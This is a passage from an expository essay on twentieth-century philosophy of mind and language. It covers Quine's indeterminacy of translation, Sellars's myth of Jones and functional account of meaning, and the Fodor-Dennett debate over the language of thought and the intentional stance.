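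- A stimulation belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence for a speaker if there is some other stimulation that makes the following true. If the linguist presented the other stimulation and asked the sentence, and then presented this one and asked again, the speaker would dissent the first time and assent the second.
- The negative stimulus meaning has the same definition with "assent" and "dissent" exchanged.
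- The stimulus meaning of the sentence is the ordered pair of the two, for that speaker, at that time and for that maximum length of stimulation.

The definition concerns what the speaker would do, so it includes stimulations that never occur. "Unicorn" and "goblin" therefore differ in stimulus meaning, although nobody will ever see either.

Stimulus meaning differs somewhat from what we ordinarily call meaning, because it can depend on what a speaker knows. Suppose a local species of fly is often found near rabbits. The man may say "yes" when he sees the fly beside something moving in the grass, while the linguist, who has never heard of the fly, would not say "rabbit". We might want to say that the man knows more about rabbits but means the same by the word. Quine doubted that any experiment could separate what a whole community means by a sentence from what everyone in it knows, so he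 had the linguist look for a close match between stimulus meanings rather than a perfect one.

The match is closest for observation sentences. An occasion sentence, such as "It's raining", is one that speakers accept or reject only after a fresh stimulation each time. Quine called an occasion sentence more observational the closer its stimulus meaning comes to being the same for all speakers of the language. "Red" is near the top of this scale and "Rabbit" a little lower. "Bachelor" is near the bottom because the sight of a man's face prompts assent only from people who know he is unmarried, and different speakers know different men. *Pursuit of Truth* (Quine 1990) defines an observation sentence as an occasion sentence on which speakers of the language can agree outright when they witness the occasion.

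### Gavagai

After enough tests, the linguist can be fairly confident that the sentence "Gavagai" has about the same stimulus meaning as "There's a rabbit". This is an ordinary inductive conclusion and could be wrong. But it does not establish what the word "gavagai" refers to. The word might apply to rabbits, to undetached parts of rabbits, or to rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life). Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are some of its parts and one of its stages, so the speaker would assent on the same occasions whichever of these the word applied to.

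Pointing can't settle whether "gavagai" refers to a rabbit, a part of one or a stage of one, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to the other two. To tell them apart, the linguist needs to ask something like "Is this the same gavagai as that?"

Suppose the linguist points to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot, asks in the local language whether this is the same gavagai as that, and the speaker says "yes". Since an ear and a foot are different parts, "gavagai" seems not to mean "rabbit part". But the linguist has assumed that a local expression means "is the same as". If it means "belongs to the same animal as", the speaker's answer is correct and "gavagai" can still mean "rabbit part".

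The linguist might point to a rabbit in the morning and to the same rabbit in the evening. The man again says "yes". The two stages are different, so his answer seems to rule out "rabbit stage". But if the expression means "is a stage of the same animal as", his answer is again correct.

Counting doesn't settle the question either. If the man looks at two rabbits and reports two gavagai, a linguist who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit stage" can render his remark as "there are stages of two animals". Each test relies on words for sameness or number, and linguists can adjust their translation of those words to keep their translation of "gavagai".

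A working linguist would choose "rabbit" without hesitation, expecting a short word to apply to a conspicuous whole. Quine thought this was a sensible rule for writing a dictionary but denied that it was a law about how people speak. His denial seems hasty, because whether people generally pick out whole animals before parts or stages is a question about people, and a linguist could have evidence about it from outside the interview.

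### The indeterminacy thesis

Quine allowed that behaviour settles a good deal. Besides translating observation sentences, the linguist can identify words for "not", "and" and "or". For example, an expression for "not" turns a short sentence the man accepts into one he rejects. The linguist can also find sentences that the man accepts whatever he has just seen, and pairs of sentences that he always accepts or rejects together.

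To translate anything else, the linguist has to divide what people say into words and guess their English equivalents. Quine called these guesses analytical hypotheses. Together they make up a translation manual, which gives an English translation for every possible sentence of the language, most of which the linguist could never test against a stimulation.

According to Quine's indeterminacy thesis, linguists could construct translation manuals that all fit everything speakers of both languages are disposed to say, yet translate countless sentences differently. Quine held that two translations of the same sentence might not be even loosely equivalent, and that one might be true and the other false.

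The rabbit example does not establish a claim this strong. "There's a rabbit" and "there's a rabbit stage" are true on the same occasions, so the example shows at most that the reference of "rabbit" is unsettled, while the translation of the whole sentence stays much the same. Quine never produced two complete manuals that disagreed as sharply as the thesis requires. He explained that this would mean translating a whole language a second time, and argued that such manuals were plausible because so few sentences can be tested. The argument is suggestive, but it leaves open whether the adjustments would work across a whole language.

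Quine also applied the thesis to translation between speakers of the same language. We normally take each of a neighbour's English words to mean what we mean by it. Quine thought that someone perverse and ingenious enough could construct a different translation manual, which attributed bizarre opinions to the neighbour but still fitted everything the neighbour was disposed to say.

So far the thesis concerns evidence, but Quine also made the contested claim that there is no fact about which manual is right. The linguist can be mistaken about the sentence "Gavagai", because its stimulus meaning either roughly matches that of its translation or does not. But for typical analytical hypotheses, he held that there is not even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about".

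Chomsky replied that the indeterminacy of translation is just ordinary underdetermination. Evidence often fails to decide between theories, and we don't usually conclude that none of them is true. Quine himself thought that physical theory goes beyond all possible observation, but he did not conclude that there are no facts about electrons.

Quine thought that choosing a physical theory settles what we say about nature but leaves translation open. Darmstadter (1974), in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*, quotes his argument from a 1970 paper. Suppose that physical theories A and B both fit all possible data, and that we adopt A. We can still translate a foreigner as believing either A or B, and Quine doubted that the question of which one the foreigner really believes was even significant.

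Quine considered a version of the objection that the foreigner's brain might settle which translation is right. His version was about people who speak both languages. He granted that a bilingual has a private way of matching the sentences of the two languages, and that it is somehow in the bilingual's nerves. But he thought another bilingual could match them differently and still have all the same speech dispositions within each language.

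Even if that is so, it follows only that speech within each language would not reveal the difference. To conclude that there is no fact about meaning, Quine needed to rule out that meaning depends on inner differences of this kind. His reason was that we learn language from public cues. But learners can acquire more than their evidence contains. If children are built alike, they may all go beyond the same cues in the same way, and there would then be a fact about which way they had gone. So the premise about learning is hard to dispute, but it does not by itself support Quine's conclusion.

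Darmstadter makes a different objection. He suggests that we predict what other people will do by imagining what we would do if we assented to the sentences they assent to. Two bilinguals who matched the sentences of their languages differently would then predict each other's behaviour wrongly, so they would have a reason to settle on one translation manual. He admits that his arguments are too weak to establish this definitely. Even if they succeed, they only limit how long the indeterminacy would last, because the bilinguals could settle on any of several manuals, and he concedes that none of these is the real translation before they do so.

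### The double standard

In section 45 of *Word and Object*, Quine applied these results to belief. In simple cases, to say that a man believes there is a rabbit there is roughly to say that he would assent to some sentence that has the same stimulus meaning for him as "there's a rabbit" has for us. Quine thought that, with some adjustment, we could even make sense of the claim that a dog believes this.

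Most reports of belief are harder because some people lie, others cannot speak, and it is often unclear how far our words may depart from those the believer would accept. Quine observed that when we quote someone directly, we report a physical event almost as we might report a bird call. When we say what someone believes, we imagine ourselves in that person's state of mind and say what would then come naturally to us. He called this an "essentially dramatic act", and we do it even for a mouse. How good the performance is depends on our purpose, so he thought that in some cases we could not say whether the report was true.

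Chisholm raised a difficulty for any attempt to explain meaning by behaviour. A man assents to "Gavagai" when he believes a rabbit is there, whether or not one is, so the explanation seems to need the notion of belief from the start. Quine answered that stimulus meaning avoids the difficulty, since it depends on the light reaching the man's eyes.

Quine admitted that the difficulty arises again for single words. In intentional terms, we could say that the man's word means "rabbit" if he is disposed to apply it to all and only the things he believes to be rabbits. But this assumes there is a fact about whether he believes them to be rabbits or rabbit stages, which is what the rival manuals disagree about. Quine concluded that the irreducibility of intentional talk and the indeterminacy of translation are closely connected, because when we talk of belief we assume definite answers that behaviour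 does not provide.

Quine and Chisholm agreed that no one can restate claims about belief in purely behavioural terms. Chisholm took this as evidence that describing the world in purely physical language leaves something out, whereas Quine took it as evidence that intentional talk has no sound basis and that a science of intention would be empty.

Their shared premise does not favour either conclusion. Quine's further reason for his was that taking talk of belief at face value means positing correct translations that no behaviour determines. He thought this promised little scientific insight if the only ground for it was that we ordinarily talk as if such translations exist. Because his objection concerns what talk of belief can explain, a psychologist could provide a better ground by showing that theories with beliefs explain more than theories without them.

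Quine proposed a double standard for talk about the mind. When our aim is "limning the true and ultimate structure of reality", we should use a language that mentions only the physical constitution and behaviour of organisms. For other purposes we may go on speaking of beliefs and wishes, a way of speaking he considered indispensable in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* (2010) similarly reports that he thought words such as "meaning" and "belief" too unclear for serious science, though he did not dismiss them as meaningless.

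### How Quine differed from Skinner

Quine took his account of a child's first words largely from Skinner. A baby happens to babble "Mama" when its mother appears, and she rewards it, so it says "Mama" again the next time it sees her. Quine noted that Skinner had critics, including Chomsky, and claimed only that the account was true of a good part of early word-learning. He added that once a child can imitate new words, learning to say them no longer depends on operant behaviour.

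Quine also said more than Skinner usually did about what the child brings to learning words. Rewarding a child for saying "red" in front of red things will make the child more likely to say it of a new red thing than of a blue one only if the child already finds red things more like each other than like blue things. He concluded that children must have standards of similarity before they learn any words. A psychologist can investigate these standards by rewarding "red" for crimson and discouraging it for yellow. If the child then says "red" of pink but not of orange, crimson is closer to pink than to orange by the child's standards.

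This partly answers Chomsky's complaint that behaviourists who appeal to generalisation must explain what counts as similar. It works for colours and faces, but it does not explain why two sentences with the same visible pattern differ in grammar.

Quine and Skinner also disagreed about what lies behind a disposition. For Quine, to call a dry lump of sugar soluble is to say that it has the same kind of hidden structure as things that have dissolved. Similarly, he took a disposition to assent to a sentence to be some "subtle neural condition" produced by learning the language. On his view, talk of dispositions stands in for a physiological explanation that nobody can yet give, whereas Skinner considered inner states irrelevant.

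Quine still defined stimulus meaning without referring to the brain. He wrote that "to look deep into the subject's head would be inappropriate even if feasible", because he wanted to describe a use of language that speakers share and can check, even if their nerves are wired differently.

Quine rejected logical behaviourism, the view that each statement about the mind can be translated into statements about behaviour. As Verhaegh explains, he did so because he held that most scientific statements can be tested against experience only in groups. In 1980 he compared mental terms to "electron spin", which physicists accept because it improves their theory as a whole. He was willing to tolerate mental terms on the same condition, as long as behaviour placed some constraint on their use. This is more permissive than Skinner's view, and it weakens the case for excluding belief from science in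 advance.

In "Mind and Verbal Dispositions" (1975), Quine distinguished mental, behavioural and physiological levels of explanation. He considered mental explanation the most superficial, and thought it hardly deserved the name. For example, we might say that a man accepts a translation because the two sentences express the same idea for him, but Quine thought this added nothing to the fact that he accepts it. Physiological explanation is the deepest, because the causes of behaviour are in the nervous system. Behavioural explanation lies between the two and describes dispositions without giving their mechanisms. Quine thought we must explain what it is to understand a sentence or translate it correctly at this level.

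By the time of *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine had accepted what the philosopher Donald Davidson called anomalous monism, the view that every mental event is a physical event but no strict laws connect mental kinds with physical kinds. A woman's belief that it will rain is a state of her nervous system, and her neighbour's is a state of his, but the two states may not belong to the same neurological type. Closer to Truth's *Quine’s Naturalized Mind and the Demoted Phenomenal* describes how Quine came to identify mental states with bodily ones by treating behavioural dispositions as physiological states.

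*On Quine’s Philosophy of Mind* (2021) argues that the resulting theory of mind is neither behaviourist nor reductive, although it explains much by appeal to dispositions. That seems a fair description of his view of the mind, as opposed to his view of language. Quine could agree that something inside the woman causes her to pick up the umbrella, but he continued to deny that strict science should classify that cause as a belief about rain.

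## Sellars on thoughts as theoretical posits

Wilfrid Sellars thought a science of behaviour could treat a belief about rain as a real inner cause and describe it as a belief about rain. Like Skinner and Quine, he started from the premise that people learn language from one another in public situations. He presents his argument in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) as a story about how people might have acquired the idea of a thought.

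The story explains how everyone can learn the word "toothache" in public when it names something that only one person feels. Anyone can say that a certain man has a toothache, but only he can report it without relying on evidence. The traditional explanation is that we notice our own sensations and thoughts and then learn words for them. Sellars thought this was backwards, because noticing that something is of a certain kind already requires the concept of that kind. He gave the name "the Myth of the Given" to the view that simply having an experience gives us knowledge of it, without our having to learn anything first.

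Sellars was also dissatisfied with the alternatives offered by behaviourists and their allies. Thoughts cannot just be remarks, because people think much more than they say, and the words they hear in imagination don't account for the rest. Ryle had treated thinking as dispositions to behave intelligently. Sellars suspected this was circular, since we seem to need the notion of thinking to explain what makes unfamiliar behaviour intelligent.

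### The myth of Jones

Sellars imagined a prehistoric community whose language describes only public things, such as stones, weather and what people do. Its members can describe dispositions, for example by saying that a neighbour would take her cloak if the sky turned grey, but they have no words for thoughts or sensations. Sellars called their language Rylean, after Ryle.

Sellars first added talk about meaning to this language. Members of the community can now say that "rot" means red, or that what someone said is true. Sellars denied that such statements are shorthand for claims about causes and effects. When we say that "Es regnet" means it is raining, we imply, but do not state, that Germans utter it in much the same circumstances as we utter "It is raining", and with similar results. With this addition, people can say that a remark is about rain before anyone has the idea of a thought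 about rain.

Next, they learn to explain what they observe by positing things they do not observe. Sellars saw no sharp break between common sense and science here. He pointed out that scientists usually start from a familiar model and add a commentary on where the comparison fails. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* gives the example of physicists who compared protons to billiard balls in being hard and round, but did not suppose that any protons had stripes.

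A genius called Jones then notices that people sometimes talk their way through a task, and at other times do it just as intelligently in silence. He proposes that in both cases inner episodes resembling speech cause the behaviour. Suppose a hungry man says "Here is an edible object" and eats it. According to Jones, an inner episode caused the man to eat, and his remark merely expressed that episode. Jones calls these episodes thoughts, and adds that they involve no hidden tongue and make no sound. Because he models thoughts on speech, he describes them, like remarks, as meaning something or being about something.

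Thoughts can therefore be real inner causes even if people get the concept of a thought from public speech. Sellars wrote that they are in people "as molecular impacts are 'in' gases", not as ghosts are in machines. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* explains, the theory of gases describes what molecules are like in themselves, whereas Jones describes thoughts only by their role. Thoughts might turn out to be events in the brain, although Jones has no idea of this. Sellars remarked that many people would already find this view reasonable.

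Jones teaches his neighbours to use his theory of thoughts. Tom can conclude from Dick's behaviour that Dick is thinking it will rain, and Dick can draw the same conclusion about himself from the same evidence. Jones then applauds when Dick says "I am thinking that it will rain" and his behaviour supports it, and frowns when his behaviour does not support it. Eventually Dick can report his thoughts fairly reliably without observing his own behaviour. He now has what philosophers call privileged access to his thoughts, although he acquired it through training. He is usually the best judge of what he thinks, but he can be wrong, and other people can sometimes correct him.

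The story assumes that this training works. The same applause might fail to teach Dick to report his blood pressure. And because Jones can check the reports only against behaviour, Dick might learn to say whatever his behaviour would lead others to expect. The same worry applies to language models trained to describe themselves. Sellars needs Dick's reports to depend on the thoughts themselves, which is plausible for human beings, but the applause does not guarantee it.

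### Evidence without definition

Tripodi, in *Revisiting the Myth of Jones*, restates the story as the claim that if people with certain concepts learned a certain theory and received a certain training, they would acquire the concept of a thought. The argument works whether or not such a community existed. If the claim is true, nobody needs to first observe their own mind to acquire that concept.

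Sellars called Jones a forerunner of behaviourism and meant this as praise for a method. In his view, a methodological behaviourist builds new concepts to explain observable behaviour, and uses ordinary talk of beliefs and wishes only as a source of ideas. This method does not imply that introspection is impossible or even unreliable. Sellars accepted it but rejected logical behaviourism, a claim about the mental concepts we already have.

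He also thought many psychologists had made the method stricter than necessary by requiring a behavioural definition for every new concept. Physicists and chemists have no such requirement. Psychologists don't have to define their concepts in terms of nerves either. Sellars imagined chemists developing a successful theory before anyone had noticed electricity or magnetism, and only later identifying some of its concepts with electromagnetic ones. In the same way, a psychologist could have good reason to posit thoughts before knowing what they are in the brain.

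For Sellars, it is part of the concept of a thought that behaviour is evidence of it. If a woman reaches for an umbrella under a grey sky, that is evidence that she thinks it will rain, and someone who could not see why would not fully understand what thinking is. But no list of actions defines the thought, because she might think it will rain and stay where she is, or reach for the umbrella to return it to a friend.

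This gives Sellars another reply to Skinner's argument for leaving out inner causes, and to Hempel's general version of it. Sellars denied that observed regularities hold reliably enough for scientists to keep them and drop the theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that theories explain why things obey observed regularities to the extent that they do. For example, people often take umbrellas when the sky is grey, but not if they have just read a forecast of dry weather. If we suppose that the sky and the forecast both affect what people think, we can explain the exceptions as well as the rule. This is a good reason to posit something inside the person, but it doesn't show that a mature science would use the everyday concept of belief.

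The story also separates the order of being from the order of knowing. Thoughts come before speech in the order of being, although we understand what a thought is by comparing it with a remark, so speech comes first in the order of knowing. The woman says "It's going to rain" because she thinks so. Heat is similar in one respect, since things are hot because of the motion of their molecules, but people understood talk about heat long before they had any idea of molecules.

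### Meaning as functional classification

If the members of Sellars's community already needed the idea of a thought to say what a remark means, Jones's theory would presuppose the concept it was meant to introduce. So Sellars needed an account of meaning that did not rely on thoughts. He held that to say what a word means is to say what role it plays. We use "'Und' means *and*" to say that "und" plays the role in German that "and" plays in English, not to connect a German word with an abstract object. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares words with chess pieces. A piece is a bishop because of what players can do with it, regardless of its material.

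Ordinary quotation marks can pick out a word by either its shape or its function, so Sellars introduced dot quotes to pick it out by function alone. A word between dots becomes a common noun for any expression, in any language, that plays the role the word plays in ours. The English "and", the German "und" and the French "et" are all •and•s. "'Und' means *and*" then becomes "In German, 'und's are •and•s", which has the same form as "In chess, these pieces are bishops". Sellars could therefore do without meanings as objects, as Quine did, and still take statements about meaning seriously.

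A word has its job because of three kinds of move that speakers make with it:

- Language entry moves go from perception to words. The woman sees the grey sky and says "It's going to rain."
- Moves within language go from words to other words. She goes on to say "I'll get wet without an umbrella." The job of "and" consists largely of such moves, for instance from "It's cold and it's wet" to "It's wet."
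- Language exit moves go from words to action. She says "I'll take the umbrella" and takes it.

The thoughts Jones posits get their content in a parallel way. The woman's thought about rain is an inner episode that grey skies tend to produce. It leads to thoughts about getting wet and helps cause her to take an umbrella. This is an early form of functionalism, the view that what a mental state does makes it the kind of state it is, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Dennett as saying that contemporary functionalism began with this proposal.

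Gauker (2026) complains that Sellars never clearly explained what these moves are and gave no basis for evaluating them. The complaint is serious because Sellars's account makes the meaning of every word depend on them. A meteorologist infers far more from "It's going to rain" than a child does, and Sellars has to say which of those inferences belong to the role of the word "rain". He can answer that two words may have roughly the same role, much as Quine's linguist settled for a rough match between stimulus meanings. But then it will often be unclear whether two people have quite the same thought. Gauker also objects that Sellars neglected communication because he modelled thinking on speech that people direct at themselves. Skinner avoided this problem because he defined verbal behaviour by its effects on listeners.

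### Following a pattern before understanding a rule

Moves in a language can be correct or incorrect, which suggests that speakers follow rules. But if children had to obey the rules of a language to learn it, they would first have to understand those rules. That would require another language in which to state them, which would have its own rules, and so on in a regress. Saying that children merely happen to do what the rules require avoids the regress, but then the rules would play no part in explaining how they speak.

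Sellars's answer was what he called pattern-governed behaviour, which follows a pattern the creature does not intend. The pattern appears because some process has reinforced the tendencies that fit it and extinguished those that do not. Bees, for example, perform a complicated dance without any idea of the dance as a whole. Each movement still occurs because it belongs to the pattern, since natural selection favoured bees that danced this way.

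Parents can produce a similar result in a child within a few years. To explain how, Sellars distinguished rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. A person can follow a rule of the first kind, such as "say this in these circumstances", only by understanding it. "Clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour" is a rule of the second kind. The person who looks after the clock has to understand it, but the clock does not. Similarly, parents hold that children ought to call red things "red", so they correct a child who does otherwise. In Sellars's words, "Trainees conform to ought-to-bes because trainers obey corresponding ought-to-dos." Later the child may come to understand the rules and train others.

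Sellars's account of how children learn to speak takes Skinner's mechanism of learning and adds standards of correctness that the trainers understand. It shares some of the weaknesses Chomsky found in Skinner's account. But Sellars's answer to the regress does not depend on reinforcement, because a child who relied mostly on innate abilities could also speak correctly before understanding any rule of grammar.

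In *Meaning as functional classification* (1974), Sellars offered a deliberately simplified version of his view, which he called verbal behaviourism. On this version, to think that it will rain is, in the primary sense, to say "It will rain". In a secondary sense, it is to have a short-term propensity to say it. A person may be on the verge of saying so but keep quiet because she is not in a thinking-out-loud frame of mind. Sellars suggested picturing this as a general on-off switch that enters a child's "wiring diagram" when the child learns to keep thoughts private.

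This simplification can look like a return to Ryle. It is useful because it lets a philosopher first work out what meaning is for speech that everyone can hear, then extend the account to silent thought. But it is not the whole truth. Someone who silently works out that she must leave early to miss the rain goes through several steps in order, and her readiness to state the conclusion does not explain how she reached it. Jones posited inner episodes to explain such cases.

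### The correspondence with Chisholm

Sellars and Chisholm argued about intentionality in letters they wrote in the summer and autumn of 1956 and published in 1958. Chisholm asked whether we should use language to explain how thoughts can be about things, or use thoughts to explain language. He favoured the second, and later wrote in *The Primacy of the Intentional* that the German word "Pferd" refers to horses because people use it to express thoughts directed upon horses.

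Chisholm's case in the letters ran roughly as follows:

1. Thoughts are about things.
2. Sentences and other linguistic items are also about things.
3. Nothing else is.
4. Thoughts would be about things even if there were no language, though they would be much cruder.
5. If there were no thoughts, marks and noises would not be about anything.
6. So thoughts are the source of intentionality.

Sellars could grant the fifth claim. On Jones's theory, meaningful speech is the outcome of thoughts, so there would be none without them. But this dependence belongs to the order of being, and Sellars had already warned in his 1956 essay that explaining meaningful speech by thoughts differs from analysing what it is for speech to have meaning. Talk of meaning applies first to speech, and Jones extends it to thoughts. So Sellars can accept the conclusion if "source" means cause, but the conclusion does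 not follow if "source" means where we must begin in order to understand aboutness.

Chisholm also took Sellars to be committed to logical behaviourism about meaning, which would treat "'Rot' means red" as shorthand for a report on how Germans behave. Sellars denied this, but his denial seems to help Chisholm. If no behavioural vocabulary can replace "means", then the community already had a special vocabulary for intentionality before Jones arrived, which is roughly what Chisholm's version of Brentano's thesis would lead us to expect. Sellars can reply that the vocabulary is special because it classifies words by their roles, and speakers can use words in those roles correctly or incorrectly. Similarly, we could fully describe how people move chess pieces without stating which moves are legal, and we would not conclude that the pieces have a mysterious extra property.

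Chisholm and Sellars can both explain why a parrot that says "It's raining" means nothing by it, so the case does not decide between them. Chisholm would say that the words mean nothing because no thought lies behind them. Sellars would say that they lack the role the sentence has for a speaker, since the parrot says them in sunshine, draws no conclusion from them, and does not take shelter. Chisholm mostly asserted that thought comes first, without showing that such roles could not account for meaning. Sellars did not describe the roles in enough detail to show that they could.

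### Animals and infants

A creature that thinks but cannot speak would be a harder case for Sellars. He never denied that babies and animals have sensations. He thought a baby can have a sensation of a red triangle without learning anything, but that this does not amount to seeing that something is red. Some philosophers held that sensing red is knowing that something is red, and that sensing requires no learning. Most of them also believed that people must learn to know such facts. These three claims are inconsistent, and Sellars rejected the first. He also thought that a sensation "of" a red triangle is not about a triangle in the way that a thought is.

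Sellars has more difficulty accounting for thought in creatures that cannot speak. His story about Jones allows creatures to think without having the concept of a thought, since if Jones is right, his neighbours had thoughts before he proposed his theory. So an infant's ignorance of its own mind does not show that it lacks one. But Jones's theory is about creatures that talk, and Sellars said it was compatible with the idea that people acquire the ability to think in learning to speak. Jones posited thoughts because people behave intelligently while silent, and the same reason seems to apply to animals that have never spoken, such as a dog that fetches its lead and waits by the door, or Tolman's rats, which seemed to find their way through mazes by an inner map.

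Sellars could extend the theory by adding to its commentary that the dog's inner states might resemble sentences in some of their causes and effects, yet lack anything like "not" or "all". In "Mental Events" (1981) he allowed that animals have representational systems without a language. That is sensible, but it concedes Chisholm's fourth claim, that thoughts could be about things without language. Fodor went further, arguing that children need an inner language before they can learn a spoken one. Sellars can still say that we understand the dog's state by comparing it with something we might say, such as "we're going out", even though the dog could have been in that state if no one had ever spoken.

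One can also doubt whether a community like Jones's is possible, as Triplett and deVries discuss in a dialogue, *Is Sellars's Rylean Hypothesis Plausible?* Research on animals adds to the doubt. In a 1978 paper on whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, David Premack and Guy Woodruff described showing a chimpanzee films of a person struggling with a problem, such as food out of reach. She usually chose the photograph that showed the solution, which they took as a sign that she recognised what the person was trying to do. If apes and infants can recognise goals without language, human beings may always have had some idea of other minds.

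This does not refute the conditional that Tripodi finds in the story, because Sellars was not writing history. But Schiller (2007), in *Psychological Nominalism and the Plausibility of Sellars's Myth of Jones*, explains why the story's plausibility still matters. If Sellars cannot say how people could have acquired awareness of their own mental states, that awareness may begin to look given after all. Recognising that someone wants a banana also takes less than having the concept of a thought, which can be true or false and can be about something absent. Children might well need talk about what people say in order to acquire that concept. If they turned out to understand false beliefs well before they can talk about meaning, the myth of Jones would describe how people could have learned about thoughts, but not how they do.

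## Fodor and Dennett on explanation by belief and desire

Sellars treated thoughts as real inner causes but left open what they are in the brain. Jerry Fodor proposed that they are sentences in an inner language, whereas Daniel Dennett thought people could have beliefs even if no separate thing in their heads corresponded to each belief. Both defended explanation by belief and desire against Skinner and against later philosophers who suspected that there are no beliefs at all.

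### The language of thought

In *The Language of Thought* (1975) and *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor defended intentional realism, the view that beliefs and desires are real inner states that cause behaviour because of their content. For Fodor, the woman at the door believes that it will rain because her brain contains a sentence with that meaning and uses it as a belief, for instance by drawing conclusions from it. If she merely hoped for rain, her brain would contain the same sentence but use it differently. The sentence is in an innate code rather than English, and Fodor thought that infants and many animals also have this code.

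Computers gave Fodor a model of how inner sentences could have effects. Suppose a machine holds the strings "P" and "if P then Q", and has a rule for writing down "Q" whenever it holds both. To apply the rule, it only has to check that the first string has the same shape as part of the second. Nothing in the machine has to understand the strings, yet if both are true, the string it writes down is also true. Fodor thought the brain works in a similar way. The form of the woman's inner sentences determines each step of the computation, and the steps fit what the sentences mean, so her thought about rain leads to a sensible thought about umbrellas.

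Fodor argued for inner sentences partly from the success of everyday prediction. In *Psychosemantics*, a stranger telephones him from Arizona to invite him to lecture there, and he says which flight he will take. Days later and thousands of miles away, they meet at the airport. Fodor remarked that if we could predict the weather this well, nobody would ever get their feet wet. He thought the best explanation of why such predictions succeed was that people really have the inner states we ascribe to them.

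But such predictions may succeed whatever is inside people. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, predicts that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. He would expect the same of Martians who could talk to us, since he need only assume that they can do arithmetic and want to answer correctly. We therefore can't infer from the prediction's success how the mathematicians' brains do arithmetic.

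Fodor's argument from productivity is more directly about the brain. There seems to be no limit to the number of thoughts a person could have. Anyone who can think about the dog that chased the cat can also think about the dog that chased the cat that ate the fish, and so on. A finite brain cannot store a separate state for each thought, so it must build thoughts from a limited stock of parts, as a speaker builds sentences from words. The main objection is that people only ever have a finite number of thoughts. The argument therefore depends on what people could think with unlimited time and memory, and someone who doubts that the brain follows rules for combining parts can also doubt that more memory would make unlimited thoughts possible.

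In 1988, Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn relied more on systematicity, which doesn't require an unlimited number of possible thoughts. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A tourist who has memorised a phrase book may be able to say only one of these, but a fluent speaker can say both, and thought seems to resemble fluent speech in this way. One would expect this if both thoughts have the same parts in a different order.

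Fodor and Pylyshyn used this argument against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. They argued that a network without sentence-like states would be able to represent both thoughts only by accident, and that a network with such states would just be a way of building a language of thought.

One reply is that sentence-like states don't guarantee systematicity either. A programmer could easily write rules that form "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Fodor has to add that the brain's rules are general, and a connectionist may add, too, that training produces networks that treat the two cases alike. Systematicity is good evidence that thoughts have some reusable structure, but this structure may not be much like a sentence.

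Fodor also argued that to learn the word "red", a child must guess what the word applies to and test the guess. The child can frame the guess only in a language that already has a term for red. It seems to follow that children cannot acquire any basic concept by learning a word. Fodor accepted this, though critics pointed out that the concept of a carburettor might then have to be innate. Sellars would have rejected the premise that learning a word requires a guess, because on his account adults can train a child to follow a pattern before the child understands anything about it.

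A theory that treats thoughts as inner sentences must also explain why one of them is about rain. A written word means something because people use it to mean that, but nobody inside the head uses the inner words. Horst (1996) therefore argues in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality* that the notion of a symbol cannot explain how mental states get their content.

Fodor held that inner words get their content from what causes them. The theory has to allow for mistakes, since a cow on a dark night may also cause someone to think "horse". He suggested that the inner word still means "horse" because cows would not cause it if horses didn't, while horses would cause it even if cows didn't. But horses cause the word only by looking like horses, so it is hard to see why this test does not make the word mean "thing that looks like a horse".

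### Three stances towards a chess program

Dennett started with how we predict behaviour, using the example of a chess-playing computer. Suppose that its opponent attacks its queen with a pawn.

One could predict the machine's reply from physics by tracing the electrical effects of the opponent's move through the circuits until the machine prints its own move. Dennett called this the physical stance. It would work in principle, but the calculation would be hopelessly long.

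A programmer might take the design stance, ignoring the circuits and assuming that the machine will work as designed. If the program lists the legal moves, scores each resulting position and selects the move with the highest score, the programmer can predict the move by going through the same steps. However, even the designers of the best programs of 1971 could no longer do this in practice.

The opponent will probably reason that the computer wants to win, knows that the pawn is attacking its queen, and will therefore move the queen to safety. This is the intentional stance, which treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. It relies on the design being good as well as on the machine working. If the program undervalues its queen, the opponent's prediction may fail while the programmer's succeeds. If someone spills water into the machine, both predictions may fail, and its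 behaviour can then be predicted only from physics.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) explains how to apply the intentional stance to people. We first assume that they believe the truths that matter to them and that their experience has made available, and that they want such things as food, comfort and survival. We then predict that they will do what is rational given those beliefs and desires. To ascribe a false belief to them, we need to explain how they came to hold it, for example that a usually reliable friend told them something untrue.

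Dennett claimed that a system has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in great detail by attributing beliefs and desires to it, and that there is nothing more to having beliefs. He denied that this makes a lectern a believer. We could say that the lectern stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. But Dennett argued that we already knew it would stay put and made up the beliefs to fit, so attributing them gave us no new predictive power.

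A thermostat is a harder case, because we can say that it turns off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough. Dennett accepted that this is true in a very thin sense. But the same device could regulate the water in a tank, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat in particular. Engineers could give it eyes that detect shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel. With each addition, it could do fewer other jobs without internal changes, and the content of its states would become more definite. Dennett thought people differ from thermostats only in degree, though the difference is enormous. Many philosophers think he set too low a standard for having beliefs, and a common counterexample is a machine that looks up all its replies in a vast table.

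Dennett's best-known example against Fodor appeared in a review of *The Language of Thought*. A designer of chess programs said of a rival program that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, because an opponent could usually chase the queen around the board. But no line of the program contained anything like "get the queen out early". The tendency resulted from many rules about other things.

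In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor replied that he had claimed an inner sentence only for thoughts that help cause other thoughts or actions, not for every belief we might ascribe. The program had no such thought about its queen, but it did represent the positions it was evaluating. This is a good reply about the program, but Fodor still needs evidence that human reasoning is more like the program's evaluation of positions than like its habit of bringing its queen out early.

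### When a pattern is real

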